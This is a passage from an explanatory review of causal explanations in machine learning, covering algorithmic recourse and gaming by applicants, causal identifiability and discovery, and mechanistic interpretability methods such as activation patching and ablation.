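However, no applicant tried either kind of advice. The researchers assumed a causal graph, estimated its equations by linear regression and chose the cost formula themselves. The advice may fail if the equations are wrong. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model.

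### Treating the symptom

The 2,500 from the applicant's family helps her get the loan, but she now owes money to her relatives as well as the bank, so she is hardly more likely to repay. The causal search misses this because it includes how the features influence each other, but not how they influence the target.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, which is a favourable decision, from improvement, which is a favourable real outcome. Acceptance without improvement is gaming. In the paper's example, a hospital uses a model to decide which visitors may enter without a recent Covid test. The numbers are invented. Half the visitors are vaccinated, and 91 percent of them are free of Covid, compared with 9 percent of the unvaccinated. Five percent of infected visitors have no symptoms, and 5 percent of uninfected visitors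 have symptoms. The causal graph is vaccination → infection → symptoms.

From these numbers, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a visitor is free of Covid, which is also the output of the best possible model:

| | No symptoms | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Unvaccinated | 0.65 | 0.01 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the hospital admits exactly the visitors who have no symptoms. A visitor with a cough can therefore get in by taking cough drops, which takes less effort than getting vaccinated. Plain counterfactuals and Karimi and colleagues' causal method both recommend this, because both look only for changes that alter the decision. But symptoms don't cause infection, so suppressing a cough doesn't change whether the visitor is infected. Among visitors who follow the advice, the model's accuracy falls from 95 to 5 percent.

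Haufe and colleagues make the same point about a genetic condition that affects behaviour. Treating the behaviour may change a model's diagnosis, but the patient still has the condition. A good model often relies on effects of the target, and the nearest counterfactual may even change a suppressor. They consider it irresponsible to use such counterfactuals as recommendations for changing the target.

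The advice may also stop working. König and colleagues retrained the model on 2,000 original records and 2,000 records from after people had followed the advice. Symptoms had become less informative, and the new model rejected all unvaccinated visitors, including those who had never had symptoms and whom the first model would have admitted. Cough drops then helped only vaccinated visitors, about 13 percent of those the first model had turned away.

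The hospital could prevent this kind of gaming by removing symptoms from the model, but accuracy would fall from 95 to 91 percent. König and colleagues prefer to keep the informative features and change the advice.

### Advice that aims at the target

Their method, improvement-focused causal recourse (ICR), looks for the cheapest action a for which

$$\gamma(a) = P\big(Y^{\text{after}} = 1 \mid do(a),\, x\big)$$

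is at least as high as a chosen level, such as 0.95. Y = 1 is the favourable real outcome, and x describes the person before the action. Only causes of the target can change it, so ICR never recommends cough drops.

Calculating γ for an individual requires the full SCM. If only the causal graph is known and no common causes are hidden, one can calculate γ for a group of people who are alike in every feature the action doesn't affect. In the Covid example, vaccination affects the only other feature, so the group includes everyone and γ is 0.91.

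The individual figure is more specific but depends on details nobody can check. König and colleagues' equation implies that vaccination protects 91 percent of people and has the opposite effect on the other 9 percent. A vaccinated visitor with symptoms would then have had a 65 percent chance of being free of Covid without the vaccine, compared with 35 percent with it. If we assume instead that vaccination never causes an infection, the 65 percent figure falls to 3 percent. Both versions have the same graph and produce the same records, and even a randomised trial of the vaccine couldn't show which is right.

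An improved applicant still needs the model to recognise the improvement. König and colleagues prove that the optimal model does so on average, provided the action changes only causes of the target, no common causes are hidden, and the model has seen similar cases in training. If every visitor got vaccinated, 86.9 percent would have no symptoms, and the average output would be

$$0.869 \times 0.995 + 0.131 \times 0.347 \approx 0.91,$$

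which is also the share who would be free of Covid. If every visitor took cough drops instead, the average output would be 0.82, although only half would be free of Covid.

This result leads to a guarantee of acceptance. Let η be the share of people whom the model accepts after the action and t the cut-off. The outputs of accepted people are at most 1 and those of the others at most t. Since the average output is γ,

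$$\gamma \le \eta + (1-\eta)\,t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \eta \ge \frac{\gamma - t}{1-t}.$$

With γ = 0.95 and a cut-off of 0.5, at least 90 percent will be accepted. For vaccination, the guarantee is 82 percent, and the true figure is 87 percent.

These guarantees apply to groups. To give one to an individual, the decision-maker needs a different model that also uses the person's earlier features and the action they took. The ordinary model uses only the new features and may miss an improvement that the SCM predicted.

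### How the three kinds of advice compare

König and colleagues compared plain counterfactuals, causal recourse aimed at acceptance, and ICR in simulations with known SCMs. They used four data sets, with ten runs of 200 people for each. The table shows three of these data sets, with individual recommendations and a target of 95 percent for the two causal methods. They retrained the models on the original type of data, without records from people who had followed the advice.

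| Data and method | Improved | Accepted | Accepted after retraining | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, all causes: plain counterfactual | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
| Three features, all causes: causal recourse | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.44 |
| Three features, all causes: ICR | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |
| Programming skill: plain counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Programming skill: causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
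| Programming skill: ICR | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid screening: plain counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Covid screening: causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
| Covid screening: ICR | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

In the programming example, an employer uses applicants' degrees, experience and activity on GitHub (a website where programmers publish code) to predict whether they have senior-level skills. The methods that aim at acceptance recommended polishing the GitHub profile, while ICR recommended getting a degree or more experience.

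Some low rates of improvement have causes other than gaming. In the first data set, all features are causes, so gaming is impossible, but the methods that aim at acceptance still improved the outcome for fewer than half. They stop once the predicted probability reaches 0.5, so a stricter cut-off would have helped on this data set.

The results after retraining are less damaging to these methods than König and colleagues suggest. They write that other equally accurate models are unlikely to accept people who follow such advice, but at least 60 percent of those people in the table were still accepted, and almost all of them were in the Covid data. The danger is greater when the new training data include people who gamed the old model, as in the cough drop example.

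König and colleagues argue that improvement benefits both the applicant and the employer. An applicant might disagree, because polishing a profile takes 0.11 units of effort and works two times out of three even after retraining, whereas gaining real qualifications takes about a hundred times as much effort. These effort figures are invented, but the conflict of interest is plausible. An employer that promised to accept applicants who polished their profiles on its advice would be committing itself to hiring unqualified people. König and colleagues add that gaming may be justified when a model's task is itself morally questionable.

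### When a partial dependence plot shows a causal effect

A hospital planning a vaccination campaign wants to know the average effect on its visitors rather than what to tell one of them. It may try to read this effect from a partial dependence plot. For an optimal model, the plot gives the same result as the adjustment formula, so it shows the causal effect whenever that formula does. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) credits Zhao and Hastie with the exact condition, that the other features satisfy the back-door criterion. The plotted feature must not influence any of them, and they must block every path between that feature and the target that begins with an arrow into the plotted feature.

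The condition holds in the job-training example if motivation is one of the model's features. Suppose half of the people are motivated, and 80 percent of them enrol, compared with 20 percent of the others. Motivated people find work with probability 0.7 after training and 0.6 without it, and the others with probability 0.3 and 0.2. Training therefore raises everyone's chances by 10 percentage points. However, 62 percent of participants find work, compared with 28 percent of non-participants, a difference of 34 points. The partial dependence plot weights the two groups equally and shows 50 percent with training and 40 percent without, which gives the correct effect of 10 points. If motivation is not among the features, the plot shows the misleading 34-point difference.

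The condition fails for the Covid model because vaccination affects symptoms through its effect on infection. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proposes a different plot that uses an SCM to show how the model's output changes when a real variable changes along with everything it influences. The table compares both plots with the real effect.

| Change in the world | Partial dependence | Output after effects spread | Share free of Covid |
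|---|---|---|---|
| From nobody vaccinated to everyone | 0.33 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.91 | 0.09 → 0.91 |
| From everyone with symptoms to nobody | 0.18 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.82 | 0.50 → 0.50 |

Partial dependence shows less than half of the effect of vaccination because it holds symptoms fixed when vaccination changes. It also shows a large effect for symptoms, although they don't affect the real outcome. The causal plot corrects the figures for vaccination but not those for symptoms, because it still describes the model's output rather than the real outcome.

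If the hospital removed symptoms from the model, partial dependence would show the correct effect of vaccination. But that model is only 91 percent accurate, and the more accurate model, which uses symptoms, gives a worse estimate of the effect.

### What plain counterfactuals are good for

Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treats features as independent. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to lay people, and may be irrelevant to the purpose of an explanation. They emphasise that people can use explanations to check their records for mistakes.

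The loan example supports them on this point. Suppose the applicant's salary was 85,000 and the bank typed 75,000 by mistake. Correcting the entry leaves her savings at 25,000, so her score rises only to 210,000 and the bank still refuses. A real raise of the same size would have got her the loan. For errors in a record, the right calculation is to change one input and keep the others fixed. Using the savings equation here would wrongly predict approval.

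Plain counterfactuals can also help someone contest a decision. Two of the five law students were black, and for both of them the nearest input with an average prediction had a higher exam score and a different race. This proves that the network's predictions for these students depended on race, though Wachter and colleagues note that proving illegal discrimination may require more evidence. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that a network ignores race. The counterfactuals for the three white students left race unchanged, even though the same network made their predictions.

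Advice about what to do would leave such information out, so König and colleagues suggest also giving a plain counterfactual to people who want to contest a decision. Karimi and colleagues would keep plain counterfactuals for checking data and testing models for fairness, but prefer to call them "contrastive" explanations.

This defence doesn't cover every use that Wachter and colleagues propose for the method, since they also recommend it as a guide to getting a better decision next time. They limit this guidance to the current model and suggest offering several different counterfactuals, but a person who reads that a higher income would have secured the loan will naturally think about getting a raise, not about the salary field on a form. A bank could prevent this misunderstanding by writing "if our records had shown" instead of "if you had earned".

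## Can the causal knowledge be obtained, and how much is enough?

A bank that wants to tell applicants what to do, and not just what its records would have had to show for a different decision, needs to know how salary, savings and repayment influence each other. Banks rarely know this. Karimi himself raises the objection that requiring the true causal model of the world for useful explanations seems to replace a hard problem with a harder one. He replies that the true causal model gives the field a definite target, much as the best possible classifier does for prediction, even though we rarely have either.

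### Graphs that fit the same data

The chain A → B → C, the reversed chain A ← B ← C and the common cause A ← B → C all imply the same independences, so observing more cases doesn't help to choose between them unless we assume something about the equations. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, explain that one can draw the whole class as a single graph, with arrows where all members agree on the direction and plain lines for the other edges.

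The collider A → B ← C is not in this class, because it makes A and C independent until we know B. We can therefore identify the graph of the breakfast example from data alone, if there are no hidden common causes and every independence in the data follows from the graph. Carbohydrate intake and diabetes are independent, and both are associated with glucose, so only C → G ← Y fits.

The size of the class varies a lot. A chain of 50 variables belongs to a class of 50 graphs, one for each possible starting variable. The random 50-variable graphs that Kugler and colleagues simulated belonged to small classes, so the data left few arrows undecided.

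*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) gives a much worse case. A coin flip sets one of ten variables to 0 or 1, and each of the others copies another variable, so all ten always match. A billion different copying arrangements would produce the same data. But if an experiment sets one variable to 0, the variables that copy it, directly or through others, are always 0 too, while the rest still vary. Ten such experiments identify the arrangement. For A, B and C, one experiment is enough, because changing B changes only its effects.

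### The causal hierarchy theorem

In the causal hierarchy theorem, Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all SCMs, knowing every answer at one of Pearl's three levels doesn't determine every answer at the next. Unlimited observations don't determine the results of all interventions, and the results of all possible experiments don't determine all counterfactuals. "Almost all" means that an SCM picked at random has zero probability of being an exception.

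The theorem is about data without causal assumptions. In the job-training example, we could work out the effect of training from observations only because we assumed a graph in which motivation was the only common cause of enrolling and finding work.

### What a perfect trial can't show

Emadi has a very simple example of the gap between experiments and counterfactuals. Let X and U be independent fair coins, and compare two models:

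$$Y = U \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y = X \oplus U.$$

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. We can read X = 1 as receiving a drug, Y = 1 as recovering, and U as something about the patient that nobody can measure.

| Patient | Y = U, without drug | Y = U, with drug | Y = X ⊕ U, without drug | Y = X ⊕ U, with drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | ill | ill | ill | recovers |
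| U = 1 | recovers | recovers | recovers | ill |

In both models, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, whether patients choose the drug or a trial assigns it. Forcing Y to some value doesn't affect X in either model. The two models therefore match on all observations and all interventions.

If an untreated patient stayed ill, U must be 0 in both models. According to the first model, the drug would have made no difference to her, and according to the second it would have cured her. No trial, however large, could show whether the drug does nothing or cures half of all patients and harms the other half. With 20 independent pairs of models like this, there are over a million combinations, and no experiment on these variables would rule out any of them.

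One could exclude the second model by assuming that effects never cancel exactly. This wouldn't help in the Covid example, where two accounts of how the vaccine works had the same graph and implied the same predictions for every trial.

### Karimi's two theorems

Karimi bases his claim that explanations need the true SCM on two theorems about his six questions, which concern the data, the model and its decisions. He calls an answer accurate and complete if it exactly matches the true SCM's prediction.

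The first theorem is that the true SCM is enough to answer all six questions, given standard assumptions such as no unmeasured confounders. This is unsurprising given his definition of a correct answer, since an SCM determines all observational, interventional and counterfactual probabilities.

The second theorem is that the true SCM is necessary. Any SCM with a different equation or noise distribution gives a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions. The proof assumes that any two different SCMs give different answers to at least one question. This assumption already contains the conclusion, because a wrong SCM that answered every question correctly would give the same answers as the true one.

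The assumption is also too strong if taken literally. If U is a fair coin, Y = U and Y = 1 − U are different equations, but they give the same answers about Y at all three levels. Only a question about U itself could distinguish them. This difference is harmless if, as *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) states, the three levels contain all the causal information in an SCM. The questions could require the true SCM only up to a relabelling of its noise.

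A more serious limitation is that the theorem shows only that a wrong SCM fails on at least one question, not that every question needs the full SCM. Suppose the drug does nothing, but an analyst believes that Y = X ⊕ U. She will correctly predict the result of every trial, and a health service could safely use her model to decide whether to buy the drug. She will be wrong only about what would have happened to particular patients.

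In his theorem, Karimi also treats the model and the world as one system. In the proof, he lists hidden common causes, reverse causation and feedback loops as obstacles to finding out how a model turns inputs into outputs. They are obstacles to learning how age affects job performance, but not to learning how the hiring model responds to age. Elsewhere in the paper, he assigns questions about how a model responds to its inputs to the model's own SCM, not the world's.

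### Counterfactuals that need less

Even some counterfactual questions don't require a full SCM. *Causal programming* (2018) points out that for certain graphs, observational data are enough to find the effect of a treatment on the people who received it.

In the job-training example, 80 percent of participants were motivated, and 62 percent of participants found work. Motivated people find work with probability 0.6 without training, and the others with probability 0.2. If the participants had not enrolled, the share finding work would have been

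$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.52.$$

This describes what would have happened to people who did enrol, but we needed only the graph and the data, not an equation for how anyone finds work.

A participant who found work may ask whether she would have found it anyway. The data can't settle this, but they limit the probability that she owes her job to the training. Of every 100 participants, 62 found work and 52 would have found it without training. If training never kept anyone from finding work, exactly 10 of the 62 owe their jobs to it, or 16 percent. The share is highest if training helped as many people as possible and kept some others from finding work. Of the 80 motivated participants, 32 would not have found work without training, so at most 32 owe their jobs to it. Of the other 20, only 6 found work, so at most 6 owe their jobs to it. The upper limit is therefore 38 out of 62,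 or 61 percent.

*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) deals with cases like this, where we can't determine a quantity exactly but can still set limits on it. The limits are often closer together when the effect is large. In the Covid example, between 90 and 100 percent of infected, unvaccinated visitors would have escaped infection if they had been vaccinated. For the drug in the coin example, the limits are 0 and 100 percent, so they don't rule out any value.

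Sensitivity analysis instead measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose nobody had measured motivation, and we knew only that participants found work 34 percentage points more often than non-participants. A hidden common cause that was 60 points more common among participants could explain the whole difference only if it raised the chance of finding work by 34/0.6, or about 57 points. Motivation raises it by 40 points, which accounts for 24 of the 34 points and leaves the true effect of 10. A sceptic who attributed the whole difference to a hidden cause would therefore have to name one with a much stronger influence than motivation.

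### Algorithms that infer graphs

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the graph from data. Many of them assume that there are no hidden common causes and that the graph is faithful, as we did for the breakfast example. According to Kugler and colleagues, faithfulness can't be tested. They give an example in which a closely related assumption about correlations fails:

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad X_2 = X_1 + N_2, \qquad X_3 = 2X_1 - X_2 + N_3.$$

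The noise terms are independent and have variance 1. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives X₃ = N₁ − N₂ + N₃. Since X₂ = N₁ + N₂, the covariance of X₂ and X₃ is 1 − 1 = 0, although X₂ directly influences X₃. X₂ and X₃ are therefore uncorrelated with each other, but both are correlated with X₁. Given this pattern, an algorithm that relies on correlations will output X₂ and X₃ as causes of X₁, when X₁ is a cause of both.

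Other algorithms can choose between graphs in the same equivalence class by making assumptions about the equations. The LiNGAM family assumes linear equations and noise that is not normally distributed. For example, suppose X and N are independent, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = X + N. Predicting Y from X by linear regression leaves the error N, which is independent of X. Predicting X from Y leaves the error (X − N)/2, which depends on Y because it is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, but 1 or −1 when Y is 0. The error is therefore independent of the predictor only in the true causal direction. With normally distributed noise, which Martin and Haufe used in their simulations of cc-Shapley, the error would be independent in both directions and the method wouldn't work.

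If hidden common causes are possible, one can use the FCI algorithm, which allows for them. But *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that such algorithms usually relax only one or two assumptions, and that no algorithm is consistently best on real data.

Simulated tests can overstate how well causal discovery algorithms work. If each variable in a chain is the previous one plus noise with variance 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and so on, so sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order. Kugler and colleagues describe an algorithm that sorts variables this way, exploiting a pattern common in benchmarks. In real data, it could give a different order if someone recorded a weight in grams instead of kilograms. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) tests algorithms under eight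 violations of their assumptions. Differentiable methods, which search for a graph by continuous optimisation, performed well in common difficult settings except when the scale of the variables changed.

### A test on company records

Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, tried causal discovery algorithms on records of 2,901 American companies over 31 quarters, covering 71 types of company action and 11 financial statement items. Three annotators, who did not see the data, judged which actions directly affect which items. Their judgments gave 222 pairs with a direct effect and 429 without one.

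For each action, the algorithms had to rank the items it directly affects above the others. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.528 to 0.700, where guessing gives 0.5. A simple correlation between each action and later values of each item scored 0.824, even though the researchers had chosen each algorithm's settings to maximize its score on the same action-item pairs.

Correlation's high score is less impressive than it looks, because ranking each item by how often other actions affect it, without using the records, scores 0.860. Ranking the actions for each item instead removes this advantage, and correlation then scores 0.643 and the best algorithm 0.579.

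Many of the actions were too rare for any method to find a small effect. In simulations, an action had to occur about 752 times for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. Of the 71 actions, 40 occurred less often than that. A few extreme values also dominated the financial data. Jonnalagedda and colleagues recommend measuring such properties before running an algorithm, since anyone can check them, unlike faithfulness or the absence of hidden common causes.

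Experts aren't a perfect source of causal knowledge either. All three annotators agreed on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the expert graph. The two algorithms that test for conditional independence were also too slow to run without restrictions. These results are a reason for caution with records like these, but they don't show that causal discovery fails everywhere.

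### Advice from an incomplete causal model

Someone who knows the causal graph but not the equations can often still give useful advice. However, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that without the true equations, no amount of data is enough, in general, to guarantee that an action will lead to a favourable decision. The exception is an action that affects no other features, such as adding to savings in the loan example.

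The proof uses two SCMs that agree on all observations and interventions. For the same person and the same action, one predicts that a third feature will be 0, and the other predicts that it will be K, which can be any positive whole number. A bank whose decision depends on this feature can't know which advice will work.

They therefore look for actions that will probably work, using two methods that both need the graph. The first assumes that each equation is an unknown function plus normally distributed noise, and averages over many functions that fit the data. The second makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average result of the action among people who are like the applicant in every feature the action doesn't affect. Both methods choose the cheapest action for which

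$$E[h] - \gamma\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[h]} \;\ge\; 0.5,$$

where h is the model's output after the action, 0.5 is the cut-off and γ sets the safety margin.

They compared these methods with ordinary ones that fit a single set of equations and treat it as true. The table shows the results for simulated loan applications with seven features. Success means that the model approves the application after the action's effects are calculated with the true equations. Cost is the size of the change relative to each feature's range.

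| What the adviser uses | Success, logistic regression | Cost | Success, neural network | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 | 100% | 11.0 |
| One set of linear equations | 19% | 15.4 | 80% | 11.0 |
| One set of flexible equations | 41% | 15.6 | 87% | 11.1 |
| Many possible equations | 100% | 18.0 | 100% | 11.7 |
| Average over similar people | 94% | 23.7 | 95% | 12.0 |

An adviser who is too sure of one set of equations recommends a change that is only just large enough, so a small error means another rejection. Allowing for uncertainty made the recommended changes 14 percent larger for the logistic regression, and 6 percent larger for the neural network, than they would be if the true equations were known. Part of the improvement must come from the safety margin, since success rates fell when the researchers reduced it. The comparison would have been more informative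 if the ordinary methods had also included a safety margin.

The choice between the two new methods depends on what the noise represents. If it represents lasting traits of the applicant, it makes sense to infer them and hold them fixed. If it represents circumstances that may change before the next application, averaging over similar people is more suitable.

These results assume that the graph is correct and there are no hidden common causes. They concern only whether the model approves the applicant, not whether the applicant becomes more likely to repay.

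### Pixels and words need variables first

The examples so far use variables like salary or glucose. A causal graph of pixels would be of little use even if we could find it, because nobody can act on a pixel in the world or think of a face as thousands of brightness values. Karimi therefore treats finding meaningful concepts as a separate task from finding the relations between them. He adds that no single division into concepts is correct for every user.

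Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, show how this can work for photographs of faces. They build a causal model of concepts such as age, grey hair and glasses. To explain a classifier's decision, they change one concept, use the causal model to work out what else would change, and have an image generator edit the photograph accordingly. They then run the classifier on the edited photograph. In one example, adding glasses to two people didn't change their classification as young, but giving the man grey hair changed his to old.

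How detailed an explanation can be depends on what one knows about the concepts. With a full SCM, one can calculate the probability that a change would have altered the decision in a particular case. If the noise distribution is unknown, one can calculate only a range for this probability. With just a graph and the conditional probabilities, one can calculate the average effects of interventions but no counterfactuals.

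In this demonstration, the researchers used a language model to set the directions of the arrows and chose a noise distribution that fitted the data. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of data can reveal the exact equations. The example therefore shows how to compute such an explanation, but it is weak evidence about how ageing changes faces. An image generator may also make unrequested changes, and the classifier may respond to those instead.

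### Is a causal model the right goal?

Association is enough for some purposes, such as those of the insurers in the pneumonia example. Karimi accepts that feature importances and saliency maps may suffice for detecting patterns, biases or anomalies, and that the causal knowledge required depends on what the user wants to do. This is a much weaker claim than his necessity theorem, and easier to defend.

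SCMs also may not match how people explain things. Karimi discusses the criticism that people think about physical events in terms of objects and forces, and ask what would have happened if an object had been absent or a reasonable person had acted differently. Such questions are hard to express with a fixed list of variables and equations.

In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) point out that even a correct SCM can be too complicated to serve as an explanation, and propose explaining single events instead. Oxygen and lightning are both causes of a forest fire, but people mention the lightning because oxygen is almost always present. Their scores reproduce this preference by comparing what happened with what would have happened under typical values of the causes, weighted by how common those values are. The scores still depend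 on counterfactuals, so when only interventional data are available, they report upper and lower limits.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving up on explaining opaque models to their users after the fact. Instead, experts would check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and would keep technical analysis of the model separate from claims about the world. Haufe and Karimi are among the paper's many authors. Checking predictions doesn't require a causal graph as long as using the model doesn't change the outcomes. Such checks would not have been enough for the pneumonia model, because its dangerous predictions agreed with the hospital's records.

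Finally, causal methods depend on assumptions that real data may not meet. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) reviews 51 publications and favours using causality as the basis for explanations, but warns that assumptions such as the absence of unmeasured confounders are hard to verify. This is a good reason to distrust a causal explanation that doesn't state its assumptions, but not to prefer advice without a graph, which also makes causal assumptions. In the loan example, such advice assumes that a raise leaves savings unchanged, which may be less plausible than a rough estimate of how much people save.

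## Does inspecting a network's internals avoid these requirements?

The causal graph of the world is hard to find, but every neural network comes with its own causal graph. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of XAI that studies this graph to work out which computations inside a network produce its behaviour. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' sample of papers from 2023 and 2024, 19 percent were about mechanistic interpretability and 18 percent were about feature attribution and saliency maps.

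There is a good case that inspecting a network's internals avoids the difficulties of the previous sections, but researchers still need data when they group internal values into variables people can understand. The network's code shows which unit feeds into which, and the weights give the exact equations. Researchers can also set any internal value to any number and rerun the same input with a different one, which nobody can do with a patient. Karimi therefore calls mechanistic interpretability a prime example of successful, exact causal discovery, but he adds that the grouping is necessary because people can't follow billions of individual values.

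### A network that checks a form

Suppose a form asks people to tick exactly one of two boxes, and a small network checks whether they did. The inputs a and b are 1 for a ticked box and 0 for an empty one. The network has two internal units:

$$h_1 = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a+b \ge 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad h_2 = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a+b = 2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - h_2.$$

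It accepts the form if the output is above 0.5.

Activation patching tests what an internal value contributes to the output. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the network:

- The clean run uses a correct form, with only the first box ticked. Here h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so the output is 1.
- The corrupted run uses a form with both boxes ticked. Here h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1, so the output is 0.
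- The patched run repeats the clean run but gives h₂ its value from the corrupted run. The output falls to 0, and the network rejects the correct form.

Patching h₁ instead changes nothing, because h₁ is 1 on both forms. The network therefore distinguishes these two forms through h₂. If the corrupted form had been empty, patching h₁ would have changed the output and patching h₂ would not, so the result depends on which inputs we compare.

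In language models, researchers usually patch larger components, such as attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. They look for a circuit, a part of the network that can produce some behaviour on its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that looking at internal representations in isolation isn't enough, because many behaviours arise from components working together across layers.

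Causal abstraction tests whether the network carries out a particular algorithm. A candidate algorithm for the form checker works out whether at least one box is ticked (P) and whether both are (Q), then accepts the form if P is true and Q is false. To test whether h₂ corresponds to Q, we take a base form with both boxes ticked and a source form with none. In the algorithm, we keep P = true from the base and take Q = false from the source, so the algorithm accepts. In the network, we keep h₁ = 1 from the base and take h₂ = 0 from the source, so the network accepts too.

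Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the two agree. For h₂ and Q, it is 100 percent over all 16 pairs of base and source. If we instead assume that h₂ means "the second box is ticked" and that the network compares this with the first box, they agree on only 9 of the 16 pairs.

### What to put in place of an internal value

Researchers often remove a component to see whether the network needs it. The network still needs a number in the component's place, just as it does for an omitted input feature. Researchers usually use zero, the component's mean over a set of inputs, or its value on another input (called resampling). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the network. Using the mean or resampling requires a set of inputs.

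The table shows how often the form checker is right when we replace h₁. In the first column of figures, all four ways of filling in the form are equally common. In the second, nobody leaves both boxes empty, and the other three are equally common.

| Replacement for h₁ | All four kinds of form | No empty forms |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50% | 33% |
| Mean | 75% | 100% |
| Resampled | 69% | 100% |

Without empty forms, h₁ is always 1, so replacing it with its mean or a resampled value changes nothing, and h₁ seems unnecessary. Replacing it with zero makes the network reject every form. Both results are correct, because the subtraction depends on h₁ being 1, but a value that is the same for all these forms doesn't help to tell them apart.

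Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same effect in a tiny network built like a language model, with weights that came from a known program instead of training. The program calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. One connection supplies only the characters' positions, which are the same in every text. Replacing its values with zero therefore changes them, but resampling them from another text does not, so the connection belongs to the correct circuit only under the first method. Three automatic search methods that use resampling had seemed to make mistakes on this network, but all three were perfect when Miller and colleagues compared their results with the resampling circuit.

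Miller and colleagues also re-tested a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early language model. The circuit completes sentences in which, for example, John and Mary go to a store and John buys flowers, so the next word should be "Mary". Its discoverers had replaced the activations outside the circuit with their means, and the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Other reasonable ways of running the test could give scores above 100 percent or below zero. They conclude that the choice of replacement is part of the question being asked. Researchers can use zeros if they want the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, or means if they take that for granted.

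The choice of replacement values can change the result a lot. In one test in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a circuit preserved 33 percent of the model's predictions when zeros replaced everything else, 5 percent with means and 3 percent with resampled values. Zeros did best because they also removed components outside the circuit that work against the prediction. Resampling can have the opposite problem and remove too little information. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studies a network that writes formulas to fit data. Even with resampled values in every component, the network predicted the sine function well, so resampling had not removed all the information about that function.

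Some methods are less sensitive to the choice of replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup components in GPT-2 that take over when others fail. Removing one component at a time identified these backups with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on what replaced the removed component. A ranking designed to find backups scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four replacements tested.

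### A finding that depended on the replacement

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether language models use different circuits for rare and common words. They gave five Pythia models a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target. For each model, they searched for circuits using words from each of four frequency bands and using a mixture, three times each, which gave 75 circuits in total.

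The circuits for different bands contained somewhat different connections. The researchers tested whether this mattered by adding the connections found in only one condition to those common to all five. The added connections improved accuracy on their own band slightly more than on the others. This advantage was statistically significant in all five models with resampling, but it almost disappeared with zeros and was not significant with means, so the researchers attribute it to resampling rather than to the models.

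The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. In the three largest models, replacing values with zeros left accuracy near chance, so no advantage could have appeared. Replacing them with means gave a larger advantage in those models than resampling did, about 5 to 7 percentage points compared with 2 to 3, but it varied too much to be significant. It is safer to conclude that the added connections mostly help with words of any frequency, and that the test can't show whether a small specialised contribution remains.

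### What a unit seems to mean

Suppose a researcher studying the form checker has only forms with the second box empty. On these forms, h₁ is 1 exactly when the first box is ticked, so it looks like a detector for the first box.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this happens in a real language model. They took neurons from BERT's last layer and looked at the ten sentences that activated each one most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of online questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

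Two annotators checked sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set held the sentences that activated a neuron most or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the neuron sets and 14 percent of the random sets. Across four text collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons produced patterns about as often as single neurons did, in 82 percent of cases, so a clear pattern isn't evidence that a neuron has a special role. The researchers think this happens because BERT represents similar sentences similarly and each collection covers only a small part of the language. The top sentences from one collection therefore tend to resemble each other, whichever neuron or combination is used to rank them.

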